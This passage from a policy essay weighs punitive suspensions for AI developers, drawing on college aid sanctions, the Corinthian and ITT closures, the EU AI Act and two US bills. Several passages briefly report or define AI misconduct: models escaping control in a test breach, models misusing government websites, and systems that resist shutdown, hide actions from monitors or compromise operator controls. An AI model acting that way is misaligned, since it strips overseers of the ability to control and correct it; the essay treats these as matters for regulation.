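Few of these students moved to equally risky colleges, so displacement offset little of the harm that the sanction prevented. Suppose 65% of them moved to community colleges and were half as likely to default there (the one-half figure is invented for illustration). The sanction would then prevent about 68% of the expected defaults, compared with 35% if community colleges were as risky as the sanctioned ones.

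The evidence on actual defaults supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In the 2018 draft, each additional sanction on a for-profit college was associated with 59 fewer borrowers at the county's for-profit colleges. Community colleges gained only about a quarter as many borrowers, and their defaults did not rise. The draft estimated that roughly 70% of the students who no longer borrowed would otherwise have defaulted. That seems too high, since a 40% default rate was enough for a college to lose all its aid. Some of the drop in defaults probably had other causes. The loan data also cover only borrowers who started repaying in 1992 or later, so they miss the effects of the earliest sanctions.

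Some students gave up on college altogether. They may not have lost much, because earlier research had found that attending a for-profit college raised earnings little, if at all, compared with not going to college.

### How far to trust the estimates

The comparison is valid only if enrollment in the affected counties would have followed the same path as elsewhere without the sanctions. The draft found no clear difference in the earlier trends of colleges that competed with a sanctioned one, but the sanctioned for-profit colleges had been growing unusually fast. The study overstates the sanctions' effect on them if that growth was about to end anyway, and understates it if the growth would have continued.

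The share of students who moved to community colleges is especially sensitive to the estimated losses at other for-profit colleges. The draft gave these average yearly changes for each sanction:

| Colleges | Change in Pell Grant recipients |
| --- | --- |
| The sanctioned for-profit college | −102 |
| About 14 other for-profit colleges, combined | −177 |
| Community colleges, combined | +117 |

On these figures, community colleges absorbed 42% of the 279 students who left for-profit colleges. If the other for-profit colleges had lost nobody, community colleges would have gained more students than the sanctioned college lost. The result depends on an estimated average loss of 13 students at each of the 14 other for-profit colleges. Between the draft and publication, the estimated loss at these colleges fell from 10% to 2%, and the estimated drop at the sanctioned college rose from about 40%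 to 68%. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

Because the study counts Pell Grant recipients, a college that can no longer offer the grants is recorded as having none, even if every student stays and pays some other way. This is probably not the main reason for the decline, because the draft found similar drops at colleges that stood to lose only loans. The data also leave out students who moved to colleges outside the federal programs, so the study may overstate how many left higher education.

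The researchers could not tell which colleges had won their appeals before 1997, so their estimates combine colleges that lost aid with colleges that were only threatened with losing it. The effect of actually losing aid was probably larger than they estimated.

Even if the estimates are right for the 1990s, they may not apply in a market where the better suppliers have no spare capacity. Brookings' *The government is sanctioning for-profit colleges. What happens to the students?* cautions that community colleges had room for the new students then but have since lost state funding.

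### Gaming the default rate

The number of colleges over the limit fell from 1,028 in 1994 to five in 2000 and none in 2003, according to GAO's *Federal Student Loans* (2018). Education officials said default rates fell partly because many of the worst colleges closed and because of training in preventing defaults. In 1998 Congress also lengthened the time a loan could go unpaid before it counted as a default, which lowered the measured rate without any change in repayment.

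Colleges could also lower the default rate through payment postponements, because borrowers who have permission to postpone count as repaying even though they pay nothing. The Education Department's inspector general found in *Audit to Determine if Cohort Default Rates Provide Sufficient Information on Defaults* (2003) that the share of borrowers with such permission rose from 10.1% to 21.7% in three years.

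Congress later extended the measurement period from two years to three, and the department first imposed sanctions based on the three-year period in 2014. Some colleges hired consultants to keep defaults out of the longer period. GAO examined nine of these firms, which served more than 1,300 colleges, and found that five had steered borrowers toward forbearance. Borrowers can arrange forbearance by phone to postpone their payments, but interest keeps adding up. One firm falsely told borrowers they could lose their food benefits if they defaulted. Another offered borrowers gift cards for choosing forbearance.

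Forbearance worked because it could delay a default past the three years in which it would count against the college. A loan is in default after 360 days without payment. A borrower who falls almost a year behind might get 18 months of forbearance, which wipes out the arrears. If she still can't pay afterward, she defaults about three and a half years after repayment began. Among borrowers who started repaying in 2013 and spent at least 18 months in forbearance, 1.7% defaulted in the first three years and 9.4% in the fourth year alone. The delay improves the college's default rate, but three years of forbearance adds $6,742 to the borrower's cost on a typical $30,000 loan.

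GAO also looked at 364 colleges whose default rates had fallen by at least 10 percentage points:

| Borrowers at these colleges | Began repaying in 2009 | Began repaying in 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaulted within three years | 26.4% | 13.4% |
| Spent at least 18 months in forbearance | 14% | 30% |
| Had paid off at least $1 of the original loan after three years | 50.5% | 25.2% |

Defaults halved, but so did the share of borrowers paying down their debt. Gaming may be one reason, but more borrowers had also joined plans that tie payments to income, and those payments can be too low to reduce the loan.

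Under the official method, 35 colleges had default rates of at least 30%, the level that leads to sanctions if it lasts three years. When GAO left out borrowers who had spent a long time in forbearance without defaulting, 265 more colleges reached that level. Leaving out people who didn't default automatically raises the rate, so the increase doesn't prove that those 265 colleges cheated. The department also objected that GAO had not compared colleges whose consultants promoted forbearance with colleges whose consultants did not.

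Some for-profit colleges also manipulated the ID numbers the department used to track them, according to a 2012 letter that Cellini and colleagues quote. The department can calculate one rate for several campuses of the same company, so a company could hide a bad campus among better ones. As with trucking companies, owners have a reason to rearrange registration numbers when penalties are tied to them.

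By 2016 the rule had almost stopped working. Ten colleges were over the limit, but eight won appeals and the department sanctioned only the other two. Those two accounted for 67 of the nearly 590,000 borrowers who had defaulted.

The numerical trigger had an advantage at first, because it led to sanctions against hundreds of colleges a year without officials having to decide whether each one deserved it. But colleges also knew exactly what the department counted and when it stopped counting, and postponing a default past that point was cheaper for them than preventing it.

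A trigger for suspending an AI developer could fail in a similar way. A developer can't postpone deaths as easily as a college can postpone defaults, but it can make them harder to connect to its model, for example by keeping fewer records of how customers use it. A trigger based on the number of incidents a developer reports would be worse, because the developer that reported the fewest would look safest. Someone other than the developer should count the incidents, and the regulator should check the count against a second measure. GAO suggested supplementing the default rate with the share of borrowers who are paying down their loans, which a college can't improve just by postponing payments.

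### Corinthian's 21 days

Corinthian Colleges did not fail because of the default-rate rule. It ran more than 100 campuses, whose 72,000 students received about $1.4 billion a year in federal aid, according to *Effect of Corinthian Colleges' Closure on Student Financial Aid* (Hegji, 2015). The department suspected Corinthian of falsifying the job placement rates it advertised and had repeatedly asked it for data over five months, according to *Corinthian Colleges may shut down* (Fortune, 2014). On June 12, 2014, the department told Corinthian it would have to wait 21 days for each aid payment.

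Corinthian received $1.4 billion a year in federal aid, so the department's 21-day delay held up about $80 million. Yet New America (2014) reported that Corinthian told investors it was unlikely to keep operating. A company with more cash could have waited three weeks. A regulator that doesn't know how much cash a company has can't tell whether a short interruption will warn the company or put it out of business.

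Officials then had to prevent a sudden collapse, so on July 3 the department released $16 million, and Corinthian agreed to sell its campuses or wind them down. A new nonprofit, Zenith, agreed to buy 53 of them. In April 2015 the department announced a $30 million fine for false placement rates at Heald College, one of Corinthian's chains. About a week later, Corinthian closed its remaining 30 campuses, which had roughly 13,500 students. It filed for bankruptcy in May.

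Taxpayers paid most of the bill. In 2022 the government canceled $5.8 billion in loans for 560,000 former Corinthian students, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department Approves $5.8 Billion Group Discharge to Cancel all Remaining Loans*. California had won a judgment of more than $1 billion in 2016, but by then Corinthian was bankrupt. Most of the $5.8 billion resulted from Corinthian's deception rather than from the sanction, since it covered students going back to 1995 and only about 15,000 qualified for cancellation because of the 2015 closures. Stopping Corinthian earlier would probably have reduced the total.

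### ITT's last two weeks

ITT Technical Institute closed even faster. On August 25, 2016, after its accreditor found it fell short of many standards, the department barred it from enrolling new students who used federal aid. ITT also had to pay current students' aid from its own funds before claiming the money back, and raise its collateral from $94 million to $247 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closure of ITT Technical Institute*. Federal aid had provided 68% of its revenue, Fortune (2016) reported.

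Twelve days later ITT closed all its campuses, leaving about 35,000 students unable to finish their programs there. It eliminated most of its more than 8,000 jobs and blamed the U.S. Department of Education's sanctions, in a statement quoted in Snopes' *ITT Technical Institute Closes Its Doors After 50 Years in Business* (2016). It filed for bankruptcy on September 16, according to the department's *Important Information for Colleges and Counselors Regarding Supporting ITT Students* (2016).

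The order let current students keep their aid, so its terms resembled Hong Kong's ban on PwC taking new audit clients. But such a restriction protects existing customers only if the company survives it. The demand for collateral was meant to protect students and taxpayers if ITT failed, but it probably made ITT fail sooner. The department estimated that the closure could make up to $500 million in loans eligible for cancellation, more than five times the collateral ITT had already posted.

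ITT's students could try to transfer their credits, but other colleges did not have to accept them. Students who used transferred credits to finish a similar program elsewhere lost the right to have their ITT loans canceled on the grounds that the school had closed. The study of the 1990s sanctions counted total enrollment over several years and did not follow individuals, so it can't show how such students fared.

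Students at Daniel Webster College, which ITT's parent company also owned, could finish the academic year there and then transfer under an agreement with Southern New Hampshire University. If the department had arranged similar agreements for ITT's campuses before it imposed the restrictions, the closure would have disrupted far fewer students' education.

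## Powers to suspend AI models in current laws and bills

AI developers face no rule like the one that cut off the colleges' federal aid, which fixed the trigger and the length of the ban in advance. The European Union can make a developer withdraw a model, and two bills in Congress would let a US cabinet secretary stop a model in an emergency. These powers are meant to prevent further harm or get a fault repaired. Current AI laws rely on fines to punish past misconduct, and the fines are small under US state laws.

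### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because these models could pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU). Developers must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk found in an evaluation of the model, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, a withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it away from current ones. The Commission can therefore decide whether a ban applies to existing users.

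Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer up to the same maximum for breaching the Act's other duties for these models, even if the developer has already fixed the problem. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue (an invented figure), the maximum would be $1.5 billion, not far below the $1.8 billion in profit that a 90-day ban cost in the earlier example.

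The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as the US government did with BP.

These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes less formal "technical compliance dialogues" as a preferred first step, with the formal powers available if the dialogues are not enough. The AI Office had already been holding such dialogues for about a year. No well-known case of a forced withdrawal or recall has occurred since August.

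Article 93 does not set a maximum length for a restriction or a timetable for lifting it. Because the Commission can request a restriction only where it is "necessary and appropriate," keeping one in place after the developer had repaired the fault would be hard to justify. A restriction therefore works best as a preventive or corrective order, with the fine as the punishment.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

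The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The July text from the Office of Rep. Trahan sets a threshold for deaths or damage and also requires that the harm involve the model doing one of three things: providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

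The Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger left no time for this, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterward. In June 2026, by contrast, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after the provisional order |
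| The Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| The provisional order lapses | 45 days after it began, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| A final order lapses | 90 days after it began, unless the Secretary renews it |

The first two orders could therefore keep a model offline for up to 135 days, longer than the punitive suspension in the hospital example. But the Secretary would have to lift each order early if the developer met the order's stated criteria or the danger passed.

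At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department that imposed the ban would judge whether it was justified.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

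Under the bill, a developer could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation of an order. The developer in the earlier example earned $20 million a day, so the fine for a single violation would not make it obey. But a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems intended to prevent another improvised ban like the one in June. But officials could try to avoid the restriction by giving a different reason, such as the risk that foreign intelligence services would get the technology, which was one of the grounds in the June letter.

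LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill and shows it still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add rules on containing models. On November 19 Lori Trahan, another sponsor, outlined a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. They thought it might have a chance of passing, although prospects for quick federal legislation looked grim.

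### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose computing power cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off particular users and report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

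A covered incident includes conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also be covered if it causes no harm, for example if a system interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

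The FRONTIER Act applies to a possible future disaster, while this bill requires the Secretary to decide that an incident has already happened. Its trigger is therefore closer to a punitive suspension's, and its thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. But the Secretary's response must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Immediacy is a reason to stop a continuing danger, and the bill doesn't tie the length of a ban to the developer's fault.

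The definition excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. It could therefore leave out events like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, although officials might argue that the test was no longer structured once the models escaped. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its orders can cover development and internal use.

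The bill asks the Secretary to consider graduated measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one capability to a full shutdown. Another option is to move dependent customers to a backup or an earlier version. In the hospital case, doctors who used the model to read scans could keep working while the developer repaired the newer version. Planning for this would reduce the collateral harm that made officials reluctant to act against auditors and banks.

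The bill is much less clear about how an order ends. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. But the bill sets no end date, requires no criteria for lifting the order and doesn't let the developer apply later to have it lifted. Few developers could find and repair a serious fault in 48 hours, so most would have to ask for reconsideration before they could show that they had fixed the problem.

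After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a developer up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. The Secretary would consider culpability, earlier violations and whether the developer had disclosed the violation voluntarily. These factors would also be sensible for setting the length of a punitive suspension, but the bill applies them only to fines.

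By September 17, 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act has become law, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### State fines and a proposed shutdown power

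California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

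A $1 million fine equals 72 minutes of profit for the developer in the example. It could encourage a developer to file a report that costs little to write, but it would be unlikely to make a developer delay a valuable release.

California may add a stronger power. On November 18, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for authority to issue emergency shutdown orders if a catastrophe were imminent, according to Hashim and colleagues. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. This power would also be preventive, so a developer could still fix its model and deploy it again without being suspended for what it had done.

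Federal law could limit what states do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, independent audit and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The list of barred obligations does not include shutdown orders, so a state might be able to keep that power but lose the reports and audits it uses to decide when to order a shutdown. The November revision would instead set a federal floor, which normally allows states to go further.

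### The White House's incident rules

The White House has demanded incident reports but hasn't said what happens to a developer that doesn't file them. In late September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a self-regulatory plan for outside audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the administration's Super Intelligence Force issued a sterner statement.

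*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the task force's statement in full. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this process "not optional." But the statement cites no law, does not define "incident," sets no deadline in hours or days and mentions no fine or suspension. Its strongest warning is that the government will not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

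Within days, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. Under the practices, which also cover near misses, developers should find the root cause and strengthen controls before a system resumes operation. A developer that followed them would in effect impose a corrective suspension on itself.

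In December the White House said that AI labs would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could discover a skipped test before anyone was hurt, but the government would need a legal power to act on the finding.

### One incident under each text

Suppose that in the hospital case 12 patients die and the damage comes to $200 million. The developer had promised in its published safety framework to run the test it skipped, and it needs three weeks to repair the safeguards. Suppose also that both bills have passed and that every law covers the developer.

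| Law or bill | Who could stop the model | How soon | For how long | How the ban ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No set timetable | No set limit | Probably when the developer has done what the Commission requested |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | At once, if there is no time for notice | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | The developer meets the criteria, the danger passes or the order lapses |
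| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | At once, after finding a covered incident | No set limit | No set procedure after the first reconsideration |
| California and New York laws | Nobody | – | – | – |
| White House statement | Nobody | – | – | – |

The FRONTIER Act might not apply, because 12 deaths and $200 million are well below its thresholds. The Secretary would have to find that the model could soon contribute to a much larger disaster. Attacks on several small hospitals would not be enough if each counted as a separate incident, but one attack on software that many hospitals share could be enough.

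If the Secretary did issue an order, the developer could apply for release after three weeks, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. A developer that met the criteria could deploy again within 35 days. It would lose $420 million to $700 million in profit, depending on how quickly the Secretary answered, plus any customers who left for good. It could also face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it had failed to follow its framework.

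Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the deaths and the damage are both above the threshold, but it is unclear whether the conduct was "unintended," because the criminals intended the model to attack hospitals and the developer didn't. If the criminals count as operators, a court would have to decide whether one party's lack of intent is enough. The case would be much easier if the model had attacked the hospitals by itself. The uncertainty matters because misuse by criminals is one of the main ways a model could cause serious harm.

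In the EU, the Commission could demand information and test the model before deciding whether to request a withdrawal. It could also fine the developer if skipping the test breached a duty under the Act. Of all the texts, the EU's comes closest to combining a ban that stops the danger with a penalty large enough to matter afterward.

None of them would keep the repaired model offline as punishment for the 12 deaths.

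### Reasons to add a punitive suspension

A corrective order costs a developer little if it can repair the fault quickly. Suppose the developer in the hospital case gained $500 million by skipping the test and releasing early. If the regulator approved its repairs after three weeks, the ban would cost it $420 million. If few customers left, the developer would still profit from skipping the test, despite being caught. A fixed 90-day suspension would cost it at least $1.8 billion.

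A fixed suspension could also apply after the danger has passed. If an agent damaged a hospital during a badly isolated test and the developer then deleted the model, there would be nothing left for an emergency order to stop. The developer's carelessness would still deserve a response, but the laws in California and New York allow only small fines.

A separate penalty might make emergency powers fairer. Officials who are angry with a developer but have only a corrective power may be tempted to delay approving its repairs or keep adding conditions. If a legislature provided a punishment with its own rules, courts could more easily require a corrective order to end once the developer had fixed the fault.

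The best alternative is a large fine, such as the EU's. It can cost a developer about as much as a suspension without taking a working product away from hospitals and other customers. A legislature that already allows such fines needs a good reason to add a punitive suspension. For instance, a developer with valuable future sales may have too little cash to pay a fine.

Developers may also report less. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as other developers trying to avoid the same failure. The administration may share this concern. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, says that in November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for incidents they report over the next 12 months.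 If this is accurate, the White House moved from threats to leniency within about five weeks.

### Due process and political misuse

A government can act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous, but that danger doesn't justify punishing someone before a hearing. In a related case, *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The US Supreme Court let the state act before a full hearing but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward, so a trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault.

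An AI developer would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it served a 90-day ban and then won its case, the court could not restore its lost customers. A punitive suspension should therefore normally start only after a hearing and a first round of court review, with an emergency order covering any danger in the meantime. This would make the punishment slow, as it was for Tesla, but only the emergency order needs to take effect quickly.

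The developer would also need a chance to dispute causation and fault, for example by arguing that the skipped test would not have revealed the weakness. Settling these questions can take months of expert evidence. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day hearing is reasonable for deciding whether a model is dangerous now, but it would be too short to establish who was to blame for the deaths.

The risk of political misuse is the most serious objection in the United States. Jackson, Freifeld and Ljunggren called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic "an extraordinary rebuke" of an American technology company. A president who dislikes a developer could press for a long suspension after an accident and overlook a similar accident at a friendlier company. The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire and who need not follow the advice of the department's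 AI security chief.

The bill would require the Secretary to give written reasons, publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. These protections would make misuse easier to notice, but they would not stop it quickly, since courts could not review most claims during the provisional stage.

A narrow punitive power could be harder to misuse than a broad emergency power. An official can describe many models as an imminent danger, but a punitive suspension would require harm that has already happened, such as 12 deaths, which an official can't invent. If the law also required proof of a broken safety rule and set the range of suspensions in advance, officials would have less room to favor one company over another. They could still choose which accidents to investigate, so an independent body should make that choice, and a judge outside the department should decide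 the case.

A legislature would also have to decide whether time offline under an emergency order counts toward the punishment, as time in jail before trial usually counts toward a prison sentence. If it does, a developer already offline for 60 days would serve only 30 more days of a 90-day suspension. Not counting the time would give developers a reason to fight emergency orders they might otherwise accept. Counting it seems better if the developer cooperated, because developers would then lose less by taking a dangerous model offline promptly.

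## How AI developers differ from the firms in the record

ValuJet's planes stood idle while the airline was grounded, but a suspended AI developer could train its next model on the computers that had served its customers. Anyone who had downloaded an earlier model could also keep running it. The largest developers differ in how well they could survive a ban. Anthropic has enough cash to go without sales for six months, while OpenAI depends on new money from investors.

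### Training during a ban

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach and the misuse of government websites by Anthropic's models, happened during testing or internal use, which a ban on deployment does not cover.

Internal use will matter more as models do more AI research. Anthropic wrote in a November filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. A ban on deployment would not stop a developer from pursuing such a plan internally.

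A ban would also free computing power that the developer could use to train its next model. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $194 million a day, and some contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use. If half of this capacity normally served customers (an invented share), a 90-day ban would free $8.7 billion worth of it. This is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of 2026, which was $8.95 billion according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen also reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. Some of the freed hardware may be poorly suited to training, but the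 sanction could still help a developer finish its next model sooner.

A regulator could prevent this by also forbidding large training runs. It would then need access to the developer's records or data centers, because outsiders can see that a chatbot is offline but not what the computers are doing instead.

### Models that anyone can download

Suspending an AI developer's right to deploy would stop its later releases and any service it runs itself, but people who had already downloaded a model's weights could keep using it, because they need only computers. By contrast, regulators could ground 737 MAX planes that Boeing had already sold, because airlines need permission to fly.

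Regulators have one other option, which is for a government to order the hosting companies within its reach to stop running the developer's open-weight models. Many people use the largest of these models through such companies because the hardware is expensive. An order could therefore cut off many ordinary users, but not a criminal group with its own servers.

A suspension is also a weaker threat to a developer that gives its models away, since the developer may earn little from deployment. If the suspension stops it from publishing a corrected version, people will go on using the faulty one, so the suspension would need an exception for repairs, as a freeze on new models would.

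Open-weight models also limit how long a ban on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability from criminals. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by some months. If the lag is six months and a regulator takes a closed model offline three months after its release, no downloadable model can do the same things for the first three months of the ban. After that, criminals can use an open-weight model instead, though the ban may still punish the developer.

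### Where customers would go

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The OpenRouter data show DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic, with OpenAI far behind, but they measure usage rather than revenue and leave out ChatGPT and most direct sales to businesses. They are therefore a better guide to where price-conscious programmers would go than to where a bank would.

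Most customers could leave without breaking a contract. Franzen reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and that much of its revenue comes without any long-term commitment. Moving a large organization still takes time. The Pentagon was eager to leave after its dispute with Anthropic, and about three and a half months later, in mid-June, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune reported. A 90-day ban could end while many large customers were still moving, and those that had finished would have little reason to return.

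Rivals might also lack the capacity to serve a suspended developer's customers. Community colleges had space to absorb students from the sanctioned for-profit colleges. AI computing power, however, is scarce enough that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term capacity, which it says costs significantly more than capacity it rents for years. If Anthropic's customers all moved to OpenAI and Google at once, those companies might have to raise prices or turn some customers away.

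A regulator could require the suspended developer to rent its computers to rivals during the ban. This would give the rivals extra capacity to keep customers supplied and leave the developer with less for training. However, the rivals might need weeks to adapt their models to unfamiliar chips, and the rental income would soften the penalty.

A suspended developer's customers might move to safer or riskier suppliers, depending on who they are. A business that left Anthropic for OpenAI would be moving to a company that had its own serious breach in July. But most businesses do little harm with any model, so their choices matter less for safety than those of the few dangerous users. A criminal will look for weak safeguards, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

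Switching to other suppliers can change the result a lot even if few users do it. In the earlier example, a 90-day ban avoided $360 million of expected harm if nobody switched. If users responsible for 40% of the harm move to equally risky suppliers, and users responsible for another 20% move to suppliers twice as risky, the ban avoids only $72 million. A regulator would learn more from tracking known attackers after a ban than from tracking market shares.

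### What customers could fall back on

Businesses are quickly coming to rely on individual AI developers. By September 30, more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in revenue over the previous year, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. Rijo also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. A ban in 2027 could therefore do much more damage than the same ban in 2025.

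Spending is an imperfect measure of dependence, because a company can spend millions on coding help that it could easily buy elsewhere. Switching is harder when a model works on its own for long periods. Anthropic wants Claude to handle assignments that last weeks, according to Franzen. If a ban interrupted an assignment, the customer would have to give a different model access to its systems and work out what Claude had already done.

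Some customers are preparing for the loss of a supplier. The Pentagon said that it would stop relying on a single AI provider. Hospitals and utilities have at least as much reason to keep a second supplier ready, though paying for two and testing both is expensive.

An older model from the same developer is the easiest substitute, as Opus 4.8 was in June. This works well if the danger comes from abilities that only the newest model has, but badly if the fault is in something the models share, such as the system for detecting criminal customers. In the hospital case, the regulator could leave the previous model online if that model had passed the test the developer skipped for the new one.

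Leaving older models online also reduces the developer's losses from the suspension. The Federal Reserve dealt with a similar problem by letting Wells Fargo make extra pandemic loans but requiring it to give up the profits. A regulator could likewise let a suspended developer serve hospitals with an older model and require it to hand over what it earned. Customers would keep their service, and the developer would still bear most of the intended financial loss.

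### A month or six months without sales

If a regulator stopped all of a developer's sales, including those of older models, and the developer cut no costs, its cash would fall each day by the amount it normally pays out.

For Anthropic, this is the $194 million a day in commitments plus about $17 million a day for staff, based on personnel costs of $3.15 billion in the first half of the year. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, or $123 million a day. A ban would increase that by the lost revenue, about $109 million a day in the third quarter. The small developer in the last column is hypothetical. It earns $3 million a month, spends $6 million a month and has $20 million in the bank.

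| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash paid out per day | $211 million | $232 million | $0.2 million |
| Used up in 30 days | $6.3 billion | $7.0 billion | $6 million |
| Used up in 180 days | $38 billion | $42 billion | $36 million |

These figures are rough. Some staff pay is in shares, which use no cash, and a real company would cut spending. But Anthropic's total leaves out marketing and other costs, and its payroll has probably grown since June.

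Anthropic could cover the cost of either ban. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion. A 180-day ban would use up less than a fifth of the total.

The period after a suspension could be harder. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its annualized revenue in October was $81 billion, so it is counting on growth. If it permanently lost a third of its business, as ChuoAoyama lost a third of its clients, its revenue would fall by $27 billion a year and it might have to renegotiate its contracts. Franzen reports that missing certain payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

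A suspension would also hurt the developer's suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, so Google could gain customers if Anthropic, a rival, were banned, but lose far more if Anthropic stopped paying. Officials deciding on a long suspension would hear from such suppliers as well as from users.

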